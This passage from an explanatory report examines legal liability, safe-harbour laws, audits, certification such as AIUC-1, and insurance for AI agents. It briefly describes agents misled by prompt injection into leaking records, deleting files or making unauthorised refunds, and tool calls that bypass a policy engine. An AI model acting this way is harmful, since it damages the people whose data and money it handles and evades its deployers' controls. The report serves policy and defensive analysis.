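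The small clinic should also consider other precautions, such as removing the agent's ability to send email outside the clinic. This would be very little burden if nobody needs that feature. A court can apply the same comparison here, and a clinic that left the permission on for no reason would have a poor defence.

The formula's weak point is the probability, because nobody has good figures on how often clinics' agents leak records. Benchmarks measure how many attempted attacks succeed but not how many attempts a clinic will face. The large clinic's engine pays for itself if it lowers the yearly risk by at least 0.8 percentage points, but expert witnesses' estimates of that risk would probably differ by a factor of ten. Juries also rarely see the formula. They are normally asked what a reasonable person would have done, so the formula is more useful as a guide to how lawyers will argue.

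A lawsuit against the developers of a free engine is less promising than one against the clinic, because the patient would have to persuade a court that unpaid developers they had no dealings with owed them a duty of care. The disclaimer in the engine's licence may not bind the patient, who never accepted the licence.

### Ohio's defence for data breaches

Ohio was the first US state to reward companies for following named security frameworks. Its law, which took effect in November 2018, gives these companies a defence against tort claims (civil claims such as negligence) that allege poor security led to a data breach. Lewis Rice's *Ohio Data Protection Act Provides New Safe Harbor for Data Breaches* (2018) explains that the law was meant to encourage companies to improve their security voluntarily.

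*Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, in the Ohio Revised Code, requires the company to "create, maintain, and comply with" a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, the ISO 27000 series and the Center for Internet Security's controls. PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, counts only alongside another recognised framework. When a framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the revised version.

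Ohio's list includes a document from the Center for Internet Security, which shows that a non-profit's work can gain legal weight without becoming an official standard. Ohio could also add OWASP's list of agent risks, although it is difficult for a company to "conform" to a list of risks. The law also considers a company's size and resources and the cost and availability of security tools, which makes it harder for a company to justify leaving out a free one.

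A company that is sued has to prove to the court that the defence applies. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* warns that this may be difficult, because many of the frameworks are general and tend to lack formal certification. The defence doesn't cover claims for breach of contract or violations of other statutes.

The law covers only some of the harm that agents can cause. If a prompt injection makes a clinic's agent send patients' records to a thief, the clinic could probably use the defence. If the agent deletes the records or pays the wrong person, the law does not apply, because nobody has acquired any personal data.

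A good test of whether the Ohio law improved security would compare the practices of Ohio companies before and after 2018 with those of similar companies in neighbouring states. Breach counts would be a poor measure, since companies with better security also detect more breaches. Utah, Connecticut and Iowa have since passed related laws, which shows that legislators like the idea but is little evidence of its effect. Hunton's point about proof is a reason to expect a modest effect, because a company gains little from a defence it may not be able to prove.

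### Texas and the NIST profile

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, offers companies that follow NIST's AI risk framework a much narrower safe harbour than many summaries suggest. It prohibits certain uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging suicide or crime, or intentionally discriminating against a protected group. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and it gives injured people no right to sue.

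The act presumes that a defendant used the reasonable care it requires, so the attorney general has to prove otherwise in court. A defendant also escapes liability if it discovered the violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or someone else
- testing, including attacks by its own testers
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, provided it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework

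The NIST framework matters only for the last of these. A company that finds a violation by testing doesn't need to follow NIST to use this defence, but a company that learns of the violation from the attorney general can't use it, even if it follows NIST perfectly. Open-source attack tests could therefore be more useful to a Texas company than a long policy document.

The attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties then range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

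Most of the act's prohibitions depend on intent, so a clinic whose badly configured agent leaked records would usually not have broken it. The patients could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the act's presumption covers only the care the act itself requires. The law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to judge whether it has changed how companies test their systems.

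### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado went furthest towards writing frameworks into AI law, but later reversed that decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination, and presumed that those who complied with its detailed duties had taken such care. It also gave a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework or a comparable one. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, companies had to demonstrate to the attorney general that they met these conditions.

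Colorado replaced that law before its start date of 30 June 2026, so one of the deadlines Microsoft cited when it launched its toolkit was gone within months. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and public benefits. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops the duty of care but retains duties to inform consumers and keep records.

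Colorado's new AI law provides no defence for following a framework, and complying with the law is no defence under any other law. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin nevertheless expects companies to keep using frameworks as evidence of reasonable care. They would be relying on ordinary negligence law, under which a court may find a framework persuasive but isn't bound by it.

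Two parts of the Colorado law are directly relevant to agents. The first defines meaningful human review, which the EU's AI Act does not. The reviewer must have training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the output. They must also consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output. An approval button alone would not meet this definition. The second part voids contracts that make one company pay for another's discrimination, so a large AI vendor can't use its standard terms to shift that liability to a small customer.

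It is unclear when anyone will enforce the law replacing Colorado's 2024 law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a hearing on the rules for 26 October. The AI company xAI had challenged the 2024 law in court with the support of the US Justice Department. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. According to the National Law Review, many of xAI's claims are moot because the duties it objected to have been removed, so the case may shrink or end.

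| | Ohio | Texas | Colorado from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defendant must prove | It follows a written programme that reasonably conforms to a named framework | It found the violation itself, in one of four ways | No framework defence |
| Who judges | The court hearing the injured person's claim | The court hearing the attorney general's case | The attorney general, then a court |
| What the protection covers | Tort claims over data breaches | Penalties under the act | Until 2030, usually 60 days to cure a violation |

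### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, a claimant must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a substantial later update can bring an older product under the directive, which is likely to happen quickly with agents.

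The directive treats software as a product however the customer gets it, including over the internet, so it covers the hosted agents that the Cyber Resilience Act mostly does not. It also applies to some products that a company puts into service without selling, which could include an agent that a bank built for itself.

The directive exempts free and open-source software if its authors develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, rather than the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for defects in it. Charging for software counts as commercial activity, and so does supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Microsoft's toolkit is a harder case because the company charges nothing for it, but the directive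 also covers products that a business gives away in the course of its trade.

Suppose a company sells an agent that tidies families' online photo collections. The agent includes a policy engine written by a volunteer and a rule against deleting originals. A bug makes the engine ignore the rule, and the agent deletes 30,000 photos. The company is liable for the loss even if it tested the engine carefully. The engine's licence doesn't protect the company, because its customers' claims don't depend on that licence and the directive doesn't let a manufacturer exclude its liability by contract. A warning in the manual to check the rules first would not make a defective product safe.

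If the company has a backup and restores the photos at no cost, the family has probably suffered no material loss. Otherwise, the family can claim the cost of recovering them. National law determines whether it can also claim for sentimental value.

The directive is stricter than negligence law but covers a limited range of harm:

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
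|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photos | Yes, for material loss |
| Causes a physical injury, or a medically recognised psychological one | Yes |
| Deletes a company's accounts | No, because the data are for professional use |
| Leaks a patient's records | Not for the loss of privacy alone, though data-protection law may help |
| Buys the wrong plane ticket | No, because the loss is purely financial |

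Most of today's agents handle messages, money and business data, so most of their mistakes fall into the last three rows. The directive could still matter a great deal for agents that control vehicles, medical equipment or household devices.

It also raises the question of who is responsible for an MCP server that a user adds to an agent. A manufacturer is responsible for outside components and connected services that it supplies or consents to, but making a connection technically possible is not enough to count as consent. The seller of an agent that can connect to any server is therefore not automatically responsible for all of them. A seller that presents a particular server as part of its product is more likely to be held responsible for it.

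A product can be defective because of a security vulnerability, for instance if it fails to meet safety-related cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act will impose such requirements from December 2027. Following a harmonised standard would help a manufacturer show that it met them, but would not make it immune from a claim. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

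The rules will differ somewhat between countries, though Baird (2026) finds that most national laws stay close to the directive's text. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) identifies differences in how much evidence a party must disclose and in the development-risk defence, which excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence would be of little use against a claim over prompt injection, because security engineers have discussed the problem publicly for years.

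### An agent's log in court

Victims of faulty software usually struggle to prove what went wrong because the manufacturer has all the records. The directive requires a defendant to hand over relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. Chambers' *Defective by Design* calls this the directive's most significant innovation. The court can limit the request to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. A defendant can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

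In the case of the photos, the log might help either side:

| What the log shows | Whom it probably helps |
|---|---|
| The agent ran with no rules loaded | The family |
| The engine allowed the deletion because no rule covered it | The family |
| The user saw the exact list of files and approved the deletion | The company |
| The engine blocked the agent, and somebody then deleted the files by hand | The company |
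| The record for that hour is missing | The family, if the company should have had it |

If the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Courts can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025) cautions that the effect will depend on national law and on how judges apply it.

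Rules that make companies disclose records in a lawsuit discourage hiding a log more than failing to keep one, since a company can't hand over a record that never existed. Other laws have to require companies to keep logs, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. In the United States, either side can generally demand relevant records during a lawsuit, and courts can punish a party that destroys them once it expects to be sued.

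Companies may also delete logs before anyone asks for them. The AI Act requires companies to keep them for at least six months, but a claimant under the Product Liability Directive normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. Colorado's requirement to keep records for three years suits litigation better, although it doesn't specify that those records must show an agent's individual actions.

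The company could have altered its own copy of the log, so a copy held by an outsider would be more persuasive. Even an authentic log may record only what the agent requested, so the family's lawyer would also want the storage service's record of what it deleted.

### Should the law protect deployers who use approved controls?

Under negligence law, even a careful company learns whether its precautions were good enough only after being sued. Safe-harbour proposals for AI try to settle this in advance. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, provided the developers publish specified documents about the model and do not act recklessly. California's SB 813, also from 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, who could then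 rely on the certificate when sued over injuries or property damage.

The main objection to safe-harbour laws is that a fixed checklist can protect careless conduct. If a law in 1928 had protected every tug that carried a radio, the owner of the *Hooper* would have had a strong defence even though the tug's radio was broken. Such a law lets an industry's written practice determine what counts as reasonable care, which Hand insisted was for the courts to decide. Companies would also have less reason to adopt better controls than those on the list. Heartland's breach illustrates the risk, since an assessor had found the company compliant with the card standard before criminals stole its data.

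Supporters can answer critics by drafting the safe harbour as a rebuttable presumption. The law would treat the company as careful at first but let the injured person prove otherwise, for example by showing that the company ignored a published warning. This would deny protection to obviously careless companies. It would also make safe harbours less attractive to companies, because they want certainty that they will be protected.

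A safe-harbour law can also include an expiry date, so that legislators have to look at the evidence before renewing the protection. Colorado's cure period ends this way in 2030. Ohio instead requires companies to adopt new versions of a framework within a year to keep their protection. A year may be too long for agents. MCP's authorisation rules changed three times between March and November 2025, and under a similar rule a company still following the March version in November would have counted as up to date.

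The best answer is to require proof that the control was operating. Ohio already requires a company to write a programme and comply with it. For agents, a legislature could be more exact and require the deployer to prove three things about the incident: the call went through the control, the control had rules loaded and blocked anything they did not permit, and a recent test had shown that the control worked. Neither the broken radio nor a toolkit with no rules would meet these requirements.

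Proof of operation also eases a problem in designing safe harbours. A general framework is hard to game, but a company may struggle to prove that it conforms, as Hunton observed in Ohio. With a precise checklist, a company can easily prove compliance but can also game the requirements. Shared test calls, some public and some secret, like those suggested for federal agencies, could give companies a clear result without rewarding paperwork. Open-source developers are well placed to write the public ones.

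A safe-harbour law would work only where companies face real liability. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, and they disagree about when people can sue over leaked data that nobody has yet misused. A deployer that expects few successful claims has little reason to pay for security controls in return for legal protection. A safe harbour might do more for agent security if legislators first made it easier to sue companies that lack basic controls.

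A patient whose records leak despite a well-run control gets no compensation under negligence law, and a safe harbour would make the patient's claim more likely to fail. A legislature could limit the safe harbour to deployers that carry insurance to compensate victims, so that a careful company avoids blame and the patient still gets paid.

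## Audits, certificates and insurance for AI agents

An insurer that promises to compensate a clinic's patients has to judge how likely the clinic's AI agent is to leak their records. The insurer could take the clinic's word that the controls work, read an outside auditor's report or rely on a certificate.

### Kinds of assurance

In a self-assessment, a company evaluates its own work, as Microsoft did with its toolkit and software vendors did on the US attestation form. In an audit, an outside party examines the evidence and reports its findings, including faults. A certifier compares the evidence with a fixed list of requirements and issues a certificate if the company meets them. Buyers can read a certificate in a minute, but it leaves out most of what the auditor learned.

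Any of these checks can be shallow or thorough. Suppose the shop with the refund agent says it blocks refunds above $500. An auditor who asks to see the rule confirms only that it exists. A more thorough auditor would submit a $5,000 refund request, then pick 50 past refunds at random to check whether the limit held all year.

Many software companies already hold one of two older kinds of assurance, a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses a service company's general security controls under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses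 risks, and accredited bodies issue the certificates.

The security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that neither was written to address the behaviour of a particular agent. A company could hold both and still sell an agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email.

### AI Verify and Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's government built its own testing software, AI Verify. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator that also promotes the technology industry, launched it in 2022 and made it open source in June 2023. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, manages it.

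The original toolkit combines a questionnaire with technical tests. The questionnaire covers 11 principles, such as transparency and human oversight, and asks for documents as proof. The tests run on the company's own model and data:

| Test | What it does |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Compares error rates between groups, such as men and women |
| Robustness | Alters the inputs slightly and measures how far accuracy falls |
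| Explainability | Estimates how much each input contributed to a result |

These tests suit a model that approves loans, but they don't cover an agent's tool calls. In 2024 the foundation added Project Moonshot, which tests language models with benchmark questions and simulated attacks. AI Verify sets no pass mark and issues no certificate, so a company that runs it is still assessing itself, though with better tools.

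IMDA and NIST published a joint mapping between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and a mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 followed. A company can use these mappings to apply the same evidence to several frameworks. The mappings match similar requirements, but meeting one framework doesn't prove that a company meets another.

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that paired companies that had deployed generative AI with outside specialist testing firms. The foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports more than 33 companies in nine places and 17 case studies. The testers examined whole applications, because a sound model can still fail once a company connects it to its own data and systems. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025), the applications included an airport assistant, a tool for money-laundering investigators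 and a fact-checker that used an agentic workflow.

The main finding was that human experts were essential at every stage of testing, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to Singapore EDB, the country's economic development board. The pilot's report also advised companies not to expect suitable test data to exist already, and to be careful when using one model to grade another. The participants were volunteers, and the pilot explored how to test applications but did not measure whether testing made them safer.

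IMDA then drafted a voluntary starter kit for testing. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the draft covered: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. A tester could treat a fraudulent refund as an adversarial attack, but the list has no separate entry for an agent that takes a wrong action by itself.

In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA launched a governance framework specifically for AI agents. Baker McKenzie (2026) summarises its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help end users act responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Singapore supplies guidance and free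 tests, but companies decide whether to use them. The foundation has about 200 member organisations, but membership is a poor measure of how many agents have been tested.

### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, ties testing to a commercial reward. It launched in 2025 with liability cover, an agent standard called AIUC-1 and audits against that standard, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

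AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to an international body of financial regulators in July 2026, includes the current requirements. There are 51 active ones, in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Each lists what a company should do and what it may add. Two bear most directly on an agent's actions:

| Requirement | The company should | The company may also |
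|---|---|---|
| Prevent unauthorised actions | Limit the agent to approved services and MCP servers, and raise an alert when it tries to go further | Run it in a sandbox, check each tool call against a policy, watch for changes to MCP tools after approval |
| Restrict unsafe tool calls | Approve the tools, validate inputs before a call runs, cap the rate and value of transactions, log every call | Require a person to approve sensitive operations |

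A transaction cap could limit the shop's losses on 200 mistaken $40 refunds if it applied to the total as well as to each payment. Checking tools for changes would catch the "rug pull" on WhatsApp users, but that control is optional (listed under "may"). The requirement that users be able to intervene while the agent is running is also optional, according to AIUC, so a company can earn the certificate without meeting it.

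According to Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, AIUC helps a company seeking certification fix gaps, then runs tests on its agent that include prompt injections and attempts at unsafe tool calls. Schellman examines the evidence for the company's controls, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and an auditor returns every year. BSI, the British standards company, now offers the audit too.

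ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to be certified. It says that agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75% of the requirements, and that one customer's agent, which answers questions about property, earned its certificate in four weeks (AiNews). Shared controls make certification affordable for small companies, but one flaw in the platform could affect every certified agent built on it.

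The insurance is optional. SafeBase (2026), whose parent company sells compliance software, says the insurance covers up to $50 million in losses from causes such as hallucinations, data leaks and intellectual property infringement.

Zeltser is mainly concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance available for certified agents. He compares AIUC to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. That is a reasonable answer if AIUC bears a large share of the losses, but it would have less reason to be strict if other insurers paid most of the claims.

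Buyers also need to check what a certificate covers. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. AIUC itself warned the regulators that a vendor's certificate doesn't show that a customer has set the agent up safely. A clinic could buy a certified agent and then give it access to every patient's record. AIUC also wants companies to reassess an agent after its model, instructions, tools or permissions change, and many agents will go through several such changes between quarterly tests.

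No public study appears to compare incidents at certified and uncertified companies. Such a study would have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek a certificate.

### What a runtime control can prove

Runtime controls can make audits cheaper, because they produce much of the evidence automatically:

| Evidence from the control | What the auditor still has to judge |
|---|---|
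| The version of the policy in force, with its hash and date | Whether the rules suit the business |
| A log of each call, the rule applied and the decision | Whether any calls went around the control |
| Results of test calls | Whether the test resembles real attacks and mistakes |
| The name of the approver and the time of approval | Whether the approver understood the request |

An auditor can investigate the second row by comparing the engine's log with the payment company's records, since the log alone wouldn't reveal refunds that aren't in it. Suppose the log shows that the engine allowed 40,000 refunds in a year, but the payment company recorded 40,120 from the same agent. The extra 120 either bypassed the engine or went missing from the log, and the shop has to explain them.

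Aguardic, which sells a policy engine, makes a similar distinction in its guide to AIUC-1. Its product supplies records of checked and blocked tool calls, but the customer has to write the list of permitted tools and the limits on their inputs.

Auditors would also benefit from a common log format. In an internet draft, a technical proposal that anyone may submit, Sharif complains that suppliers use incompatible formats and that current logs offer no protection against tampering. The first complaint is fair, but the second is too broad, since Microsoft's toolkit links its log entries with hashes to make tampering detectable.

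Free testing software can help a company prepare for an audit, but some claims about its coverage need careful reading. *AIUC-1 Pre-Certification*, by msaleme, advertises an open-source program with 209 tests and reports that it covers 100% of the requirements in AIUC-1's reliability group and 43% of those in its accountability group. The 100% includes the requirement for outside testing of tool calls, which a company can't meet by running the program itself. The 43% includes naming an accountable person for each kind of change, which no test program can do for a company.

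### Insurers in 2026

Most insurers know much less than an auditor about their customers' agents, and many are preparing to avoid the risk. In January 2026, the main supplier of standard American policy wording introduced forms for excluding AI from coverage, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

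An approved exclusion lets an insurer leave AI out of a policy, but the insurer might not do so for every customer. Many existing policies do not mention AI and probably still cover it. CSIS's claim that insurance has become the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States is therefore premature, though it may become more accurate after the next round of renewals.

A few insurers have gone the other way:

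| Insurer | What it offers or asks |
|---|---|
| CFC | Explicit AI cover in seven product lines since June 2026 |
| Munich Re | Cover for the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself |
| Beazley | Cover that depends on answers to questions about AI governance |
| AIUC | Cover linked to AIUC-1 certification |

CSIS says such policies have limits of only $25 million to $50 million. AIUC links coverage most directly to particular controls, and Beazley makes its questions a condition of coverage, but no insurer appears to have published a discount for a policy engine or any other single control.

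The large clinic from the negligence example shows why a discount would matter. A leak there would cost $3 million, and on the same invented figures the yearly chance of one is 2% without a policy engine and 0.5% with it. Ignoring overheads, a fair yearly premium would be $60,000 without the engine and $15,000 with it. The engine costs $24,000 a year, so with that discount the clinic would save $21,000 a year by installing it.

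If half the clinics have a working engine but the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge them all about $37,500. A clinic that spends $24,000 on the engine then gets no discount on its premium. Insurance would then weaken the clinic's reason to be careful, because the insurer would pay for the leak either way. Evidence from runtime controls could solve this problem if the insurer trusted it.

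### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, has existed for more than 20 years, long enough to judge whether insurers improve their customers' security. CSIS says that underwriters' demands determined what corporate security looked like in practice. That is hard to reconcile with its other conclusion, that the market never developed the means of verification insurers needed to control risk.

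MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) concluded in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* that insurance had done less for security than policymakers had hoped. After heavy ransomware losses around that time, many insurers began to require multi-factor login. This requirement probably did more than years of advice, because companies that didn't meet it could lose their cover or pay far more for it.

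However, insurers mostly checked by questionnaire. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor login, but Travelers said this protected only the firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation. Travelers had discovered the problem only after the attack, too late to prevent it, and cancelling the policy left less money for anyone the attack had harmed.

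In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' questionnaires with their claims. It found that secure configuration of computers was among the controls most strongly linked to fewer incidents, and that multi-factor login helped much less unless a company used it everywhere. The study relied on companies' own answers. It also can't isolate the effect of one control, because well-run companies tend to do many things right. Insurers of agents have no comparable record of claims yet.

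### Government-licensed private verifiers

An insurer has no duty to protect people whose losses it doesn't cover. In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", a system that would add a public authority. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The government would inspect the regulators and could withdraw a licence. Hadfield and Clark hoped that competition would produce better methods than an agency could write into a rule.

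California's SB 813 began as a voluntary version of this idea and changed a great deal on its way into law:

| Version | Who approves the verifiers | What approval by a verifier does in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Defeats claims for injury or property damage, except over intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Attorney general | Creates a presumption that the developer took due care, which the injured person can rebut |
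| Law signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that under the bill's first version, a company could notice serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system, deploy it anyway and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian the system killed. Verifiers competing for customers would also have a reason to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, considered itself one of the few organisations qualified to become a verifier.

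The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to hire a verifier, so a clinic that avoids audits faces no penalty under this law. Both developers and agent deployers can use the verification system, and a clinic could show a good audit to a court. The agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

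Other proposals are mandatory but cover fewer companies. The Illinois legislature passed a bill in 2026 that requires yearly outside audits of large-model developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. Neither bill would cover a bank or hospital that connects an agent to its customers' records. Connecticut's new pilot would allow up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

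LawAI objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. California's law forbids a verifier from accepting a fee that depends on the result, but a strict verifier can still lose next year's contract to a lenient one.

A stronger remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own assessors. Tech Policy Press describes a plan in which a common fund, financed by companies and donors, would select and pay the assessors. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this approach. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. Compared with auditors hired by the factories, these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they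 audited polluted less.

The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. A second inspector can repeat a pollution reading more easily than a judgement about whether an agent's rules suit a hospital. Repeat checks would work best for the parts of an agent audit that have a clear answer, such as whether a forbidden call ran.

LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that approves a dangerous system loses its own money. This gives the insurer a better incentive than a fee does, but only up to the policy's limit and only for harm that leads to a successful claim. If a state made this insurance compulsory while most insurers were excluding AI, many companies would have to stop using agents or break the law. CSIS suggests that the federal government could share the largest losses, as it does for nuclear accidents, leaving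 private insurers with a risk small enough to price.
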